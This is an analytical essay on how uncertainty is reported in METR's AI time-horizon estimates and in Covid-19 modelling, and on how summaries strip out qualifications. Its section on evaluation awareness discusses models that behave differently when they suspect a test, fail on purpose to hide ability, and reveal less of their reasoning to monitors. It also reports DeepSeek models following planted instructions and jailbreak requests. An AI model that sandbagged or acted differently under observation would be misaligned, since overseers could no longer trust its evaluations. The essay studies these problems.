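| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 32% |
| 144 hours | 20% |

METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours when it made this estimate, so the last two rows are extrapolation. The 80% horizon is also calculated from the fitted curve rather than measured separately. Two numbers determine the whole curve, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, as METR pointed out in a January 2026 note.

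METR gets its interval by bootstrapping, which treats its tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks it might have used. A program draws task families at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original suite contains. It then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Because the program draws families as well as individual tasks, the interval accounts for similarity between tasks in the same family. It is an interval for generalised accuracy in NIST's sense, which is why METR's intervals are wide.

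### Running out of hard tasks

Estimating a 50% horizon requires some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. As models improved, METR began to run out of tasks they could not do:

| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original | 56 minutes | 28 minutes to 1 hour 34 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Original | 2 hours 18 minutes | 1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes |
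| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Enlarged | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Enlarged | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Enlarged | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The top of the interval rose fastest. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, evaluators cannot tell from its results how much harder a task it could solve. Opus 4.6 had solved most of the long software tasks at least once, and Cotra adds that it solved four of them reliably. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying of that measurement, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

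METR had already enlarged its suite in January 2026, from 170 tasks to 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that this raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of the original 14, and used estimates for the rest. The bootstrap treats every task length as exact, so the interval narrowed partly because METR had added tasks whose length it had not measured.

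Mythos Preview exceeded what the suite could reliably measure. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and when METR published the result in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Yet Mythos Preview's interval was narrower than Opus 4.6's, with a top about 6 times the bottom, compared with about 12 times for Opus 4.6. A bootstrap can only resample the same five long tasks, not add a harder one that the model might have failed, so a narrower interval at this level does not mean a better measurement. IHME's intervals also narrowed in May 2020, just as they began to miss more often.

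Kinniment and colleagues set out METR's current position in an update of 20 November 2026, and in its title they describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". The longer tasks they added help with the shortage of tasks at the top of the range, but any task whose length is only an estimate also adds uncertainty that a bootstrap over tasks does not count.

The new open-ended tasks are harder to score. In one, according to Newsroom America, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Others depend on human judges, such as the METR staff who assessed evaluations that models had designed. A program can check whether software works, but two researchers may disagree about whether an idea is useful. This disagreement adds another source of error, which METR largely avoided when it marked everything automatically.

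### Errors that redrawing the tasks cannot reveal

The bootstrap repeats the same calculation on different selections of tasks. If the calculation or the task lengths contain a mistake, every repetition contains it too. METR's March note estimated the size of several such errors. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added a separate analysis of the human times. The first four rows below come from METR and the last two from ErnestScribbler:

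| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in the curve fitting | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Allowing for noise in human task times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, but usually a change of 5% to 10% |
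| Counting failed human attempts | 28% to 47% higher |
| Assuming all human times are too long or too short by the typical difference between people | Lower or higher by a factor of 2.3 |

METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake on 3 March 2026. Its software had applied a regularisation penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% success line at a longer task length, so their estimated time horizons were too high. The bootstrap applied the same penalty to every resample, so it could not have revealed the problem.

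The choice of curve can also make a model's 50% horizon shorter when the model gets better. In its data for Opus 4.6, METR changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. Under the standard curve, a strong model almost never fails a very easy task. The real model did fail a few, and the curve could fit those failures only by becoming shallower overall, which stretched it further to the right. Without them the curve became steeper, with β rising from roughly 0.56 to 0.9.

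METR tried eleven alternatives for Opus 4.6. Estimates from the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. The one that gave all models the same slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Fithian improved on that version by letting the relationship between human time and difficulty bend. This substantially changed the estimates for six older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new values fell outside METR's published 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the different curves nearly coincided.

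Human times are a larger problem at the top of the range. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths estimated without a timed attempt fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are more likely to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if error made it look longer. To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave a central estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. But adding about as much noise as the data already contained could leave the horizon unchanged or raise it by 150%, so the correction is very uncertain.

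A model may also have seen the answers to the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, in training. Without those tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five AI research tasks from a set called RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of the five, a task on which Opus 4.5 had never succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects the drop merely shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate when the suite has so few long ones.

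METR concludes that its estimates generally stay within the published intervals under other reasonable analysis choices. This is true when each change is made alone, but most of the changes lower the best models' 50% horizons. When METR used only private tasks, adjusted for noise and allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, all together, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 9 minutes, just below the bottom of its interval. The main correction that would raise the horizons is to account for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. Someone who gives up on a task after six hours would probably need more than six hours to finish it. In its January note, METR defends the omission on the grounds that people often fail for reasons unrelated to a task's length.

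Anyone using METR's 12-hour estimate should therefore regard the lower half of its interval as more likely than the central estimate suggests. That doesn't make the estimate careless, because the interval includes the uncertainty from task selection, which METR still thinks is the largest source.

### Why the trend is firmer than any one horizon

METR mainly wanted to know how fast time horizons were growing, and many of these errors have little effect on that estimate. Suppose the best model's measured horizon rose from 1 hour to 16 hours in two years, which is four doublings, or one every six months. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, the true horizon rose from 30 minutes to 8 hours, which is still four doublings. But if only the longest times are twice as long as they should be, the true horizon rose from 1 hour to 8 hours, which is three doublings, or one every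 eight months.

In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the individual horizons changed much more. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take relative to the easy ones, and the doubling time could change. This possible bias remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test it.

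Fithian's analysis also supports the trend. Fithian estimated each model's ability from how many tasks it solved and how hard the tasks were for AI, without converting the result into hours. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly reproduced METR's plot. The fit did not use the models' release dates, so it could not have built steady growth over time into the result. Converting ability into human hours makes METR's chart easy to understand, but it is the weaker part of the method.

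Comparisons between models are also more precise because the models attempt the same tasks. Suppose one model solves 30 of 50 tasks and another solves the same 30 and ten more. The margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 11 points, whereas it would be about 18 if the models had taken separate tests. In its January note, METR says that its intervals for comparisons are somewhat narrower for this reason, but that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

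The long-run trend is more certain than any recent change in it. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings, so a twofold error in the length of the longest tasks changes the total by only one doubling in 13. Over a year with three doublings, the same error would change the total by a third. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks lack measured human times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

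When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the two suites shared many tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trend curves to the enlarged suite's results. All four fit the past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that horizons have been growing exponentially than that a future milestone will arrive on any particular date.

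How much an error matters depends on the decision. A horizon that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 is off by about 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress at the 131-day rate. That may be tolerable for a government planning several years ahead, but it is much more serious for a company deciding whether today's model can be left to do a day's work.

### Weak elicitation and artificial tasks

A bootstrap resamples attempts the model has already made. If the testers gave the model poor tools or too small a budget, every attempt was affected, and the interval shows how well the model performs when badly equipped.

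METR saw a small example of how test software can affect results when it moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a framework from the AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, and that of o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. The differences in success rates were statistically significant for both models, and METR suspected that the old set-up had elicited slightly stronger performance. Both set-ups were competent and came from experienced testers. A determined user with months to experiment could find a larger improvement, and repeating the original test can't put an upper limit on it.

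Models can also score too well by exploiting a flaw in the marking instead of doing the task. METR uses software to search for such cases and has several people review them before it finalises the scores. Both elicitation and marking therefore depend on the testers' judgement, and an interval computed afterwards does not include uncertainty about their decisions.

METR's intervals also don't reflect how closely the tasks resemble real work, because redrawing software tasks cannot reveal how a model performs on other kinds of task. The known differences are far larger than the intervals. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that required a model to use a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio applied to a model with a 12-hour software horizon, its horizon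 for such tasks would be between 7 and 18 minutes.

Even within software, METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. A program may pass every test and still be too badly written to maintain. AI companies can also train models on any task that can be marked automatically, so models get a lot of practice at such tasks. METR argues in its January note that this makes it hard to build an automatically marked benchmark that does not overestimate performance on real work.

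Results on ordinary office tasks are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that led its general capabilities index. The tasks come from one small organisation, and a model can be very useful without meeting that standard. But the result agrees with the internal company data Naam used to argue that benchmark horizons are much longer than the tasks AI can reliably do at work.

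METR's interval applies to software tasks like those in its suite, so these findings do not show that METR measured its own tasks badly. An employer or minister usually has a much broader range of work in mind, but widening the interval to cover all of that work would make the interval useless for tracking progress in software. Measuring the other kinds of work separately, as METR has begun to do, is more informative.

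### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, correct or not, that it is being tested. It matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave. Suppose evaluators put a model in 1,000 situations where it could deceive its user, and it never does. The usual calculation then gives 95% confidence that the true rate of deception is below about 0.3%. But if the model treated every situation as a test, the result applies only to situations it treats as tests. Another 9,000 such trials, again with no deception, would lower the limit to about 0.03% without making the result any more relevant to real use.

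If a model recognises that it is being tested, more trials may only improve the estimate of how it behaves when tested. The REACT-1 infection survey did not have this problem. People changed their behaviour when they read about the virus, but swabbing noses did not change how the virus spread, so more swabs gave a better estimate of how many people were infected.

Recent work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that models' suspicion of being tested is a serious problem. In one test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Evaluators can notice this suspicion when a model mentions it in the reasoning text it writes while planning its actions. Developers often have a second AI model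 read this text to catch harmful behaviour. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. If models reveal less of their reasoning, evaluators will also find it harder to tell when a model suspects a test.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave exactly as it would otherwise, so suspicion alone does not prove that a test is misleading. Evaluators can look for a difference in behaviour by comparing trials in which the model mentions a test with trials in which it does not. But the two groups may differ in other ways, since an artificial scenario is more likely to arouse suspicion and may also make it easier to behave well. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

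The error can go in either direction. A model that behaves better under observation will seem safer than it is, while one that breaks a rule because it thinks the scenario is fictional may seem more dangerous than it would be in real use. A model that mistakes real work for a test could do real damage while treating the consequences as imaginary. In a test of ability, a model that recognised the test and had a reason to hide its ability might fail on purpose, which would make its measured time horizon too low.

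### How this compares with structural uncertainty in epidemic models

In both fields, the reported range leaves out uncertainty about whatever the calculations hold fixed. Researchers varied 19 inputs to CovidSim, but every run used CovidSim's equations. METR redraws its tasks many times, keeping the same type of curve and the same human times in each repetition. Because these ranges take thousands of calculations to produce, they can look like a thorough account of the uncertainty.

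However, METR's intervals are less overconfident than many epidemic forecasts were. On some days in spring 2020, IHME's 95% intervals missed the next day's deaths in more than half of US states. Most of the known errors in METR's analysis are too small to move its estimates for the best models outside its intervals, which are wide enough to discourage anyone from relying on the exact figure. Readers are more likely to err by applying an interval for self-contained software tasks to every kind of work, which is like using a forecast of hospital deaths to plan for care homes.

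Forecasters could also check their intervals against what later happened, but nobody observes a model's true time horizon. The nearest equivalent is to measure the same models again with different tasks. METR did this for 14 models in January 2026, and the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. This is mildly reassuring, but most of the tasks were in both suites, so the estimates should have been close even if the intervals were too narrow to cover results from an entirely new set of tasks.

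The evidence from different analysts is also less independent than it was in the pandemic. In March 2020, SPI-M-O could compare four papers whose models had quite different structures. Fithian, ErnestScribbler and Moss each built a different analysis, but all three used METR's tasks and results. Their agreement on the broad trend makes a statistical mistake unlikely, but it cannot rule out a problem with the tasks themselves. Epidemic models fitted to the same faulty case counts could likewise agree with each other and still be wrong.

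## How summaries drop qualifications

Many people who rely on an epidemic model or an AI evaluation never see its uncertainty interval. They see one number in a summary, a minister's statement or a headline, often written by someone working from another summary. These writers may leave out the number's range, the conditions it depends on or the comparison behind it, and sometimes readers can no longer tell what it measures.

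A writer may drop qualifications to save space, a reader may notice only what fits an existing belief, or someone may prefer a version that serves their interests. Cuts made to save space should not consistently favour one side, and saving space cannot explain a change that saves no words. If prior belief is responsible, people with different views should draw different conclusions from the same result. If self-interest is responsible, the new wording should benefit whoever changed it, but sincere belief can have the same effect, so who benefits does not alone prove a motive.

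### From a model to 23,000 deaths

In the executive summary of its second report, published in November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry stated that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England. The figure came from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021), in which Knock, Whittles and colleagues fitted a transmission model to hospital admissions, deaths, swab tests and antibody surveys from England's seven health service regions, then reran it with the lockdown on a different date.

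The model estimated 48,600 deaths up to 1 July 2020 with the lockdown as it happened, and 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400) with a lockdown one week earlier. The central estimates differ by 23,000 deaths. Subtracting each end of the range from 48,600 gives a saving of roughly 10,000 to 33,000 lives, but this range is only rough because it treats 48,600 as exact.

Knock and colleagues wrote that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths by this much. They also warned that it could have led to a larger second wave unless the government also brought forward its autumn restrictions. The paper's abstract kept "could have" but gave only a rough halving of deaths, with no range.

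Neil Ferguson, one of the paper's authors, cited the work in his 2023 witness statement to the Inquiry. He gave a 48% reduction in deaths up to the end of November 2020, without a range. The Inquiry's summary applied the 48% to deaths up to 1 July. The number is hardly different, since the paper's central estimates for July give 47%, but the November figure also suggests that an earlier lockdown would not merely have postponed the deaths to the autumn.

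*Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, a letter from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's secretary to the statistics regulator, quotes the Inquiry's main report, which "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" led to 23,000 fewer deaths. In the executive summary, this became a claim that modelling "has established" that deaths "would have been reduced by 48%". The Inquiry's still shorter "In Brief" version said that "modelling shows" there "would have been" about 23,000 fewer deaths.

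Heather Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, mixed the two when she presented the report. Arab News quotes her as saying "the evidence suggests" deaths would have been reduced by 48%.

Press reports varied more. The Irish Times wrote in the headline of *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) that an earlier lockdown "may have saved 23,000 lives". Tanner (2025), a report for a doctors' website, was headlined *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds*. This headline omitted the model, the uncertainty and the one-week delay, though the opening sentence mentioned the delay. The web address of NDTV's report called the figure "excess deaths", a different quantity. Excess deaths are the difference between recorded deaths and the number expected in normal times, whereas the 23,000 is the difference between two runs of a model.

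Lack of space explains why a headline omits a range of 10,000 to 33,000, but not the use of "established", since "suggests" is shorter. The Irish Times also managed to include "may have".

Summaries also dropped qualifications when their writers had no stake in the findings. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* said in its title that the delayed lockdown "led to 23,000 avoidable deaths". The chambers represents bereaved families at the Inquiry, so it had a reason to prefer firm wording, but the Inquiry had already used that wording, and news outlets that represented no one at the Inquiry used similar terms.

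The writer's existing belief plausibly explains the word "established". The Inquiry had already concluded from a large body of evidence that the lockdown came a week too late, and someone summarising that conclusion could easily have treated the model as proof of it. But neither the Inquiry nor the statistics regulator has published evidence of how the sentence was drafted.

### What the regulator found

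The Office for Statistics Regulation has no statutory power over the Inquiry, but it investigated after someone raised the wording with it. In a letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the regulator's director general (Humpherson, 2026) stressed that it was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions on the timing of lockdowns, but made two criticisms of the summary.

Humpherson wrote that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated confidence in the 48% figure. He also pointed to the uncertainty from modelling assumptions, which an interval does not include.

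Another model shows how much those assumptions can matter. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* also simulated starting England's voluntary and mandatory measures a week earlier. It estimated 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, slightly above the top of the rough range from Knock and colleagues. It also estimated 21,000 fewer deaths in hospital, but this doesn't confirm the Inquiry's figure of 23,000 because it excludes people who died elsewhere. The figure that the summary stated with false certainty could therefore be too low as easily as too high.

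The regulator also criticised how the Inquiry's summary described the counterfactual. On 16 March the government had advised people to avoid social contact, and on 23 March it had ordered them to stay at home. The summary described a mandatory lockdown on 16 March. But when Humpherson's office asked Ferguson, he confirmed that the model had moved both steps a week earlier, with the advice on 9 March and the lockdown on 16 March.

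As a simplified example, suppose there are 1,000 new infections on 9 March. The daily number doubles every four days if the government does nothing and every eight days once it issues its advice, and it starts to fall when the lockdown begins.

| | Daily infections on 16 March | Daily infections when lockdown begins | Reduction in peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on 16 March, lockdown on 23 March | 3,400 | 6,200 | |
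| Lockdown on 16 March, no earlier advice | 3,400 | 3,400 | 45% |
| Advice on 9 March, lockdown on 16 March | 1,800 | 1,800 | 70% |

These growth rates are only illustrative, and the paper's reduction in deaths was about half. But in any such model, moving only the lockdown earlier saves fewer lives than moving both steps earlier, if the advice slows the epidemic. Someone planning for the next pandemic could read the Inquiry's summary and credit the mandatory lockdown with preventing deaths that the earlier advice would also have helped prevent.

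The Inquiry did not introduce this confusion. Humpherson acknowledged that the paper had not spelled out the counterfactual, and Ferguson's witness statement described it only as moving the lockdown from 23 March to 16 March. The wording had varied since June 2020, when Ferguson gave MPs an earlier estimate. The *Independent* reported that a "lockdown" a week earlier could have halved the death toll, but Ferguson's later account of that evidence refers to "interventions". He says "halved" was deliberately conservative, because the epidemic was doubling about every four days. At that rate, introducing every measure a week earlier would cut infections by about 70%, as in the last row of the table.

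Connah accepted the criticism about certainty, writing that "established" was "too definitive", and blamed the attempt to condense an 800-page report into a short summary. The Inquiry promised to publish his letter alongside the report and said it had introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, a spokesperson also blamed the need to condense the report.

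Connah did not accept that the second criticism changed anything, because the paper had not made the counterfactual clear. That is a good defence of whoever wrote the summary, but readers still associate the number with the wrong policy.

Connah's stronger argument is that the Inquiry's conclusion did not depend on this model. Hallett found that an earlier lockdown would have saved "many thousands of lives", and even the bottom of the rough range, about 10,000, fits that description. The vaguer phrase was therefore better supported than the precise number reported in the headlines.

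### R as a single number

SPI-M-O normally gave the reproduction number, R, as a range, but the public often heard one value. In early June 2020, modellers at Public Health England and the University of Cambridge estimated R in north-west England at 1.01, and news outlets announced in headlines that R there had risen above 1. An estimate so close to 1 could not show whether infections were rising or falling.

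In a similar example from England's second lockdown, Knock and colleagues estimated that R would have been 1.05, with a range of 0.97 to 1.14, without the immunity people had gained in the first wave. Reporting only 1.05 would imply that the epidemic would have grown, but the range includes values below 1, at which it would have shrunk.

Small differences in R add up quickly. Suppose R is between 0.9 and 1.1, and each round of infection takes five days. After 30 days, 1,000 daily infections would become about 530 at the bottom of the range and 1,770 at the top. Reporting that R "is 1" suggests a stable epidemic when infections could be nearly halving or nearly doubling each month.

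The need to be brief is enough to explain why summaries drop the range around R. Readers want to know whether R is above or below 1, and a single number seems to be enough to settle that. Dropping the range can make the epidemic look better or worse than the evidence supports, so the omission has no consistent slant that would suggest a vested interest.

### How long can an AI work alone?

METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes, not by how long the AI runs, so a model might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, or work on it all night and fail. Many people would still take the estimate to mean that the model can work alone for nearly five hours.

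The misreading also omits the 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from an unsupervised worker. METR (2026) warned in its January note that its tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human projects require collaboration, so it is unclear what a horizon of several years would mean for such work.

In a February 2026 article about these errors, MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) recommended the article as "particularly nuanced". But the article reported that METR's researchers doubted their caveats would survive, however carefully they wrote them.

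The magazine returned to the subject in November, when METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, the magazine said people often misread the original chart because METR's measures are complex. The name "time horizon" also makes one misreading likely, because it doesn't indicate that the time is how long the tasks take a human.

The description in Newsroom America's summary of the November article highlights that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Further down, the summary reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Someone who read only the description would miss this improvement, so in this case shortening made AI look weaker.

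The same summary also changed the meaning of another number. Newsroom America says METR found that AI might be accelerating AI progress at Anthropic "by a factor of two". The nearest figure in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an overall pace of 1.9 times the historical rate, and METR guessed that AI assistance caused most but not all of the increase. Rounding 1.9 to two matters little, but the summary credits AI with the whole increase, which drops METR's comparison between progress with and without AI assistance.

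Compression explains these errors better than it explains the larger claims people have based on the chart. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) calls the chart a Rorschach test, in which people see different things in the same inkblot. Technology optimists used it to argue that AI able to do most skilled human work was close, people worried about safety used it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, and chief executives changed their strategies because AI might replace whole departments. The chart measures neither jobs lost nor the chance of disaster, so these readers added claims of their own as well as leaving out qualifications.

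Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, found the same overgeneralization on social media soon after METR published the original paper. METR had not claimed that its results applied to tasks in general, but none of the posts Marcus saw mentioned that they might not. Transformer argues more broadly that flawed research can persuade even experts if it gives "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative".

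This case best supports prior belief as an explanation, because people with different hopes and fears drew different conclusions from the same chart. But the evidence consists of observations by journalists and critics, none of whom measured what readers believed before they saw the chart. The optimists and the worriers also agreed that AI was advancing quickly, and some may have reached that view partly because of METR's results. A few of the chief executives may also have wanted a reason to cut staff, but The Star's description does not show that.

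### DeepSeek and the Commerce Secretary

At the end of September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The announcement presented the results alongside a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, so readers can compare the two directly.

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

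| Lutnick's statement | CAISI's finding | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "American AI dominates" | The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every performance benchmark | Four models from two companies became all of American AI |
| DeepSeek is "trailing far behind" | The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more | A gap that varied by subject became one general gap |
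| Relying on "foreign AI" is "dangerous and shortsighted" | DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack and more willing to answer malicious requests | One Chinese company became every foreign company |

CAISI's own wording was ambiguous in places. If a DeepSeek model solves 50 tasks out of 100, a model that solves "20% more" could solve 60 or 70. CAISI also found that software agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. That could mean 12% compared with 1%, or 60% compared with 5%, and a company deciding whether to use the model would need to know which.

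The result for malicious requests was clearer because it included both rates. When testers used a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of such requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This supports a serious warning about DeepSeek, but a buyer can't use it to judge a model that wasn't tested, such as a French one.

Lutnick was right about the direction of the results. The American models did better overall, and the security tests gave reason to be careful with DeepSeek. But he turned a comparison of particular models into a judgement about countries.

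The evidence that interest shaped the wording is stronger here than in the pandemic cases. Every change in the table favours American companies, which the Commerce Department exists partly to promote, and the government's AI Action Plan had called for evaluations of Chinese models. Compression is a weak explanation, because "DeepSeek" is shorter and more accurate than "foreign AI". Lutnick may also have believed that American AI was safer, and it is unclear from the statement whether belief or interest mattered more.

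### Safety conclusions without the reasoning

A qualification can also be missing from the original report. In the summer of 2025, critics argued that leading AI developers were leaving out qualifications when they published test results and then declared that a model lacked dangerous capabilities.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Stein-Perlman mainly criticised the companies for not explaining how they got from the scores to the conclusion, or what score would have changed their minds.

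OpenAI's model o3, for example, did well on one of its four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not explain why these results meant o3 had not already reached that point. On cyberattacks, OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. OpenAI had not said what would count as sufficient.

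Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently help people through the key stages of developing a weapon. It mentioned open-ended testing by experts but shared results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 needed less protection than Claude Opus 4 and repeatedly noted that Sonnet was less capable, but Stein-Perlman observes that a less capable model can still be dangerous.

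How a company reports repeated attempts can also change what a score means. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. Its score is 10% if it gets one attempt, but its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The 10% figure is more useful for someone who will accept the first answer, and the 65% figure for someone who can easily recognise a good one. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

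Poor elicitation can make a conclusion wrong as well as unexplained. Meta reported a score of 5% on one set of cyber tests, but other researchers raised it to 100% with better methods. Stein-Perlman says the model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's reasoning was wrong because its tests hadn't ruled out danger.

None of the companies replied in the discussion below the post. One commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that tests rarely require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can pass them and still be of little practical use to an attacker. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe. The commenter also agreed that Anthropic should have explained its reasoning.

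A developer may also be justified in withholding test questions or experts' findings about dangerous biology, because those details could help attackers. But OpenAI could have named a pass mark for its hacking challenges without helping attackers. Stein-Perlman concedes that some of the companies' decisions may have been better than they appeared in their published summaries.

Most of these examples come from models released in the first half of 2025. By August, some companies had begun to rely more on safeguards than on claims that a model lacked the ability to do harm. A report that relies on safeguards still needs to explain its reasoning, but a high test score no longer contradicts its conclusion.

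These reports had room for a few sentences on what each threshold meant, since Anthropic devoted 30 pages of one system card to alignment. Commercial interest is a plausible reason for leaving this out, because a company earns money from a model only after deciding that it is safe enough to release, and most of the gaps Stein-Perlman found made the models look safer. But Stein-Perlman calls the examples of poor elicitation cherry-picked, so they cannot show how often such gaps favour the company. OpenAI's warning that its models were on the cusp and Anthropic's decision to treat Opus 4 as possibly dangerous also went against their commercial interests. Developers who already believed a model was safe might have thought the step from score to conclusion too obvious to write down, and nothing in the published reports rules that out.

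## Who can check the evidence

Nobody can tell from a stated range alone whether to believe it, and most readers assume that someone independent has checked the figures. Checking them requires the data, the method and candid answers from the people who did the work. Early in the pandemic, the British public did not even know which scientists were advising ministers.

### What SAGE published

SAGE first met about the new virus in January 2020. Ministers regularly said that they were following the science, but the government did not publish a list of SAGE's participants until 4 May. The first minutes came out on 29 May, more than two months into the lockdown. Vallance had told MPs in April that secrecy protected members' personal security and kept lobbyists away from them. The secrecy also prevented other scientists from seeing which fields had no experts on SAGE and which of its assumptions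 they could correct.

Even the published minutes emphasised consensus more than differences of opinion, as Ferguson (2023) concedes in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*. They could also understate a warning. According to openDemocracy's *Government's pandemic modellers 'weren't given key policy information'*, Graham Medley told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that by the end of February 2020 it was clear the NHS would be overwhelmed. The Inquiry's lawyer pointed out that the 25 February minutes mentioned only a need for worst-case planning, and asked why the modellers had not simply said the NHS would be overwhelmed. Medley replied that nobody was keeping it secret and that the lawyer should ask the people who wrote the minutes.

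### Rerunning Report 9

Imperial College published Report 9 on 16 March 2020 without the code that produced it. Ferguson explained on Twitter that the program, CovidSim, was thousands of lines of undocumented code, written more than a decade earlier to model influenza. Imperial released a cleaned-up version about six weeks later. Some programmers found that it could give different results when run twice with the same settings, and argued that governments should disregard CovidSim.

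In June, Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, ran CovidSim independently and reproduced Report 9's main results with small differences. His check answered the suspicion that the published numbers came from a programming fault or could not be reproduced, but it could not show that the model's assumptions were right. Other researchers later used the code to test how much the results changed when CovidSim's inputs were varied.

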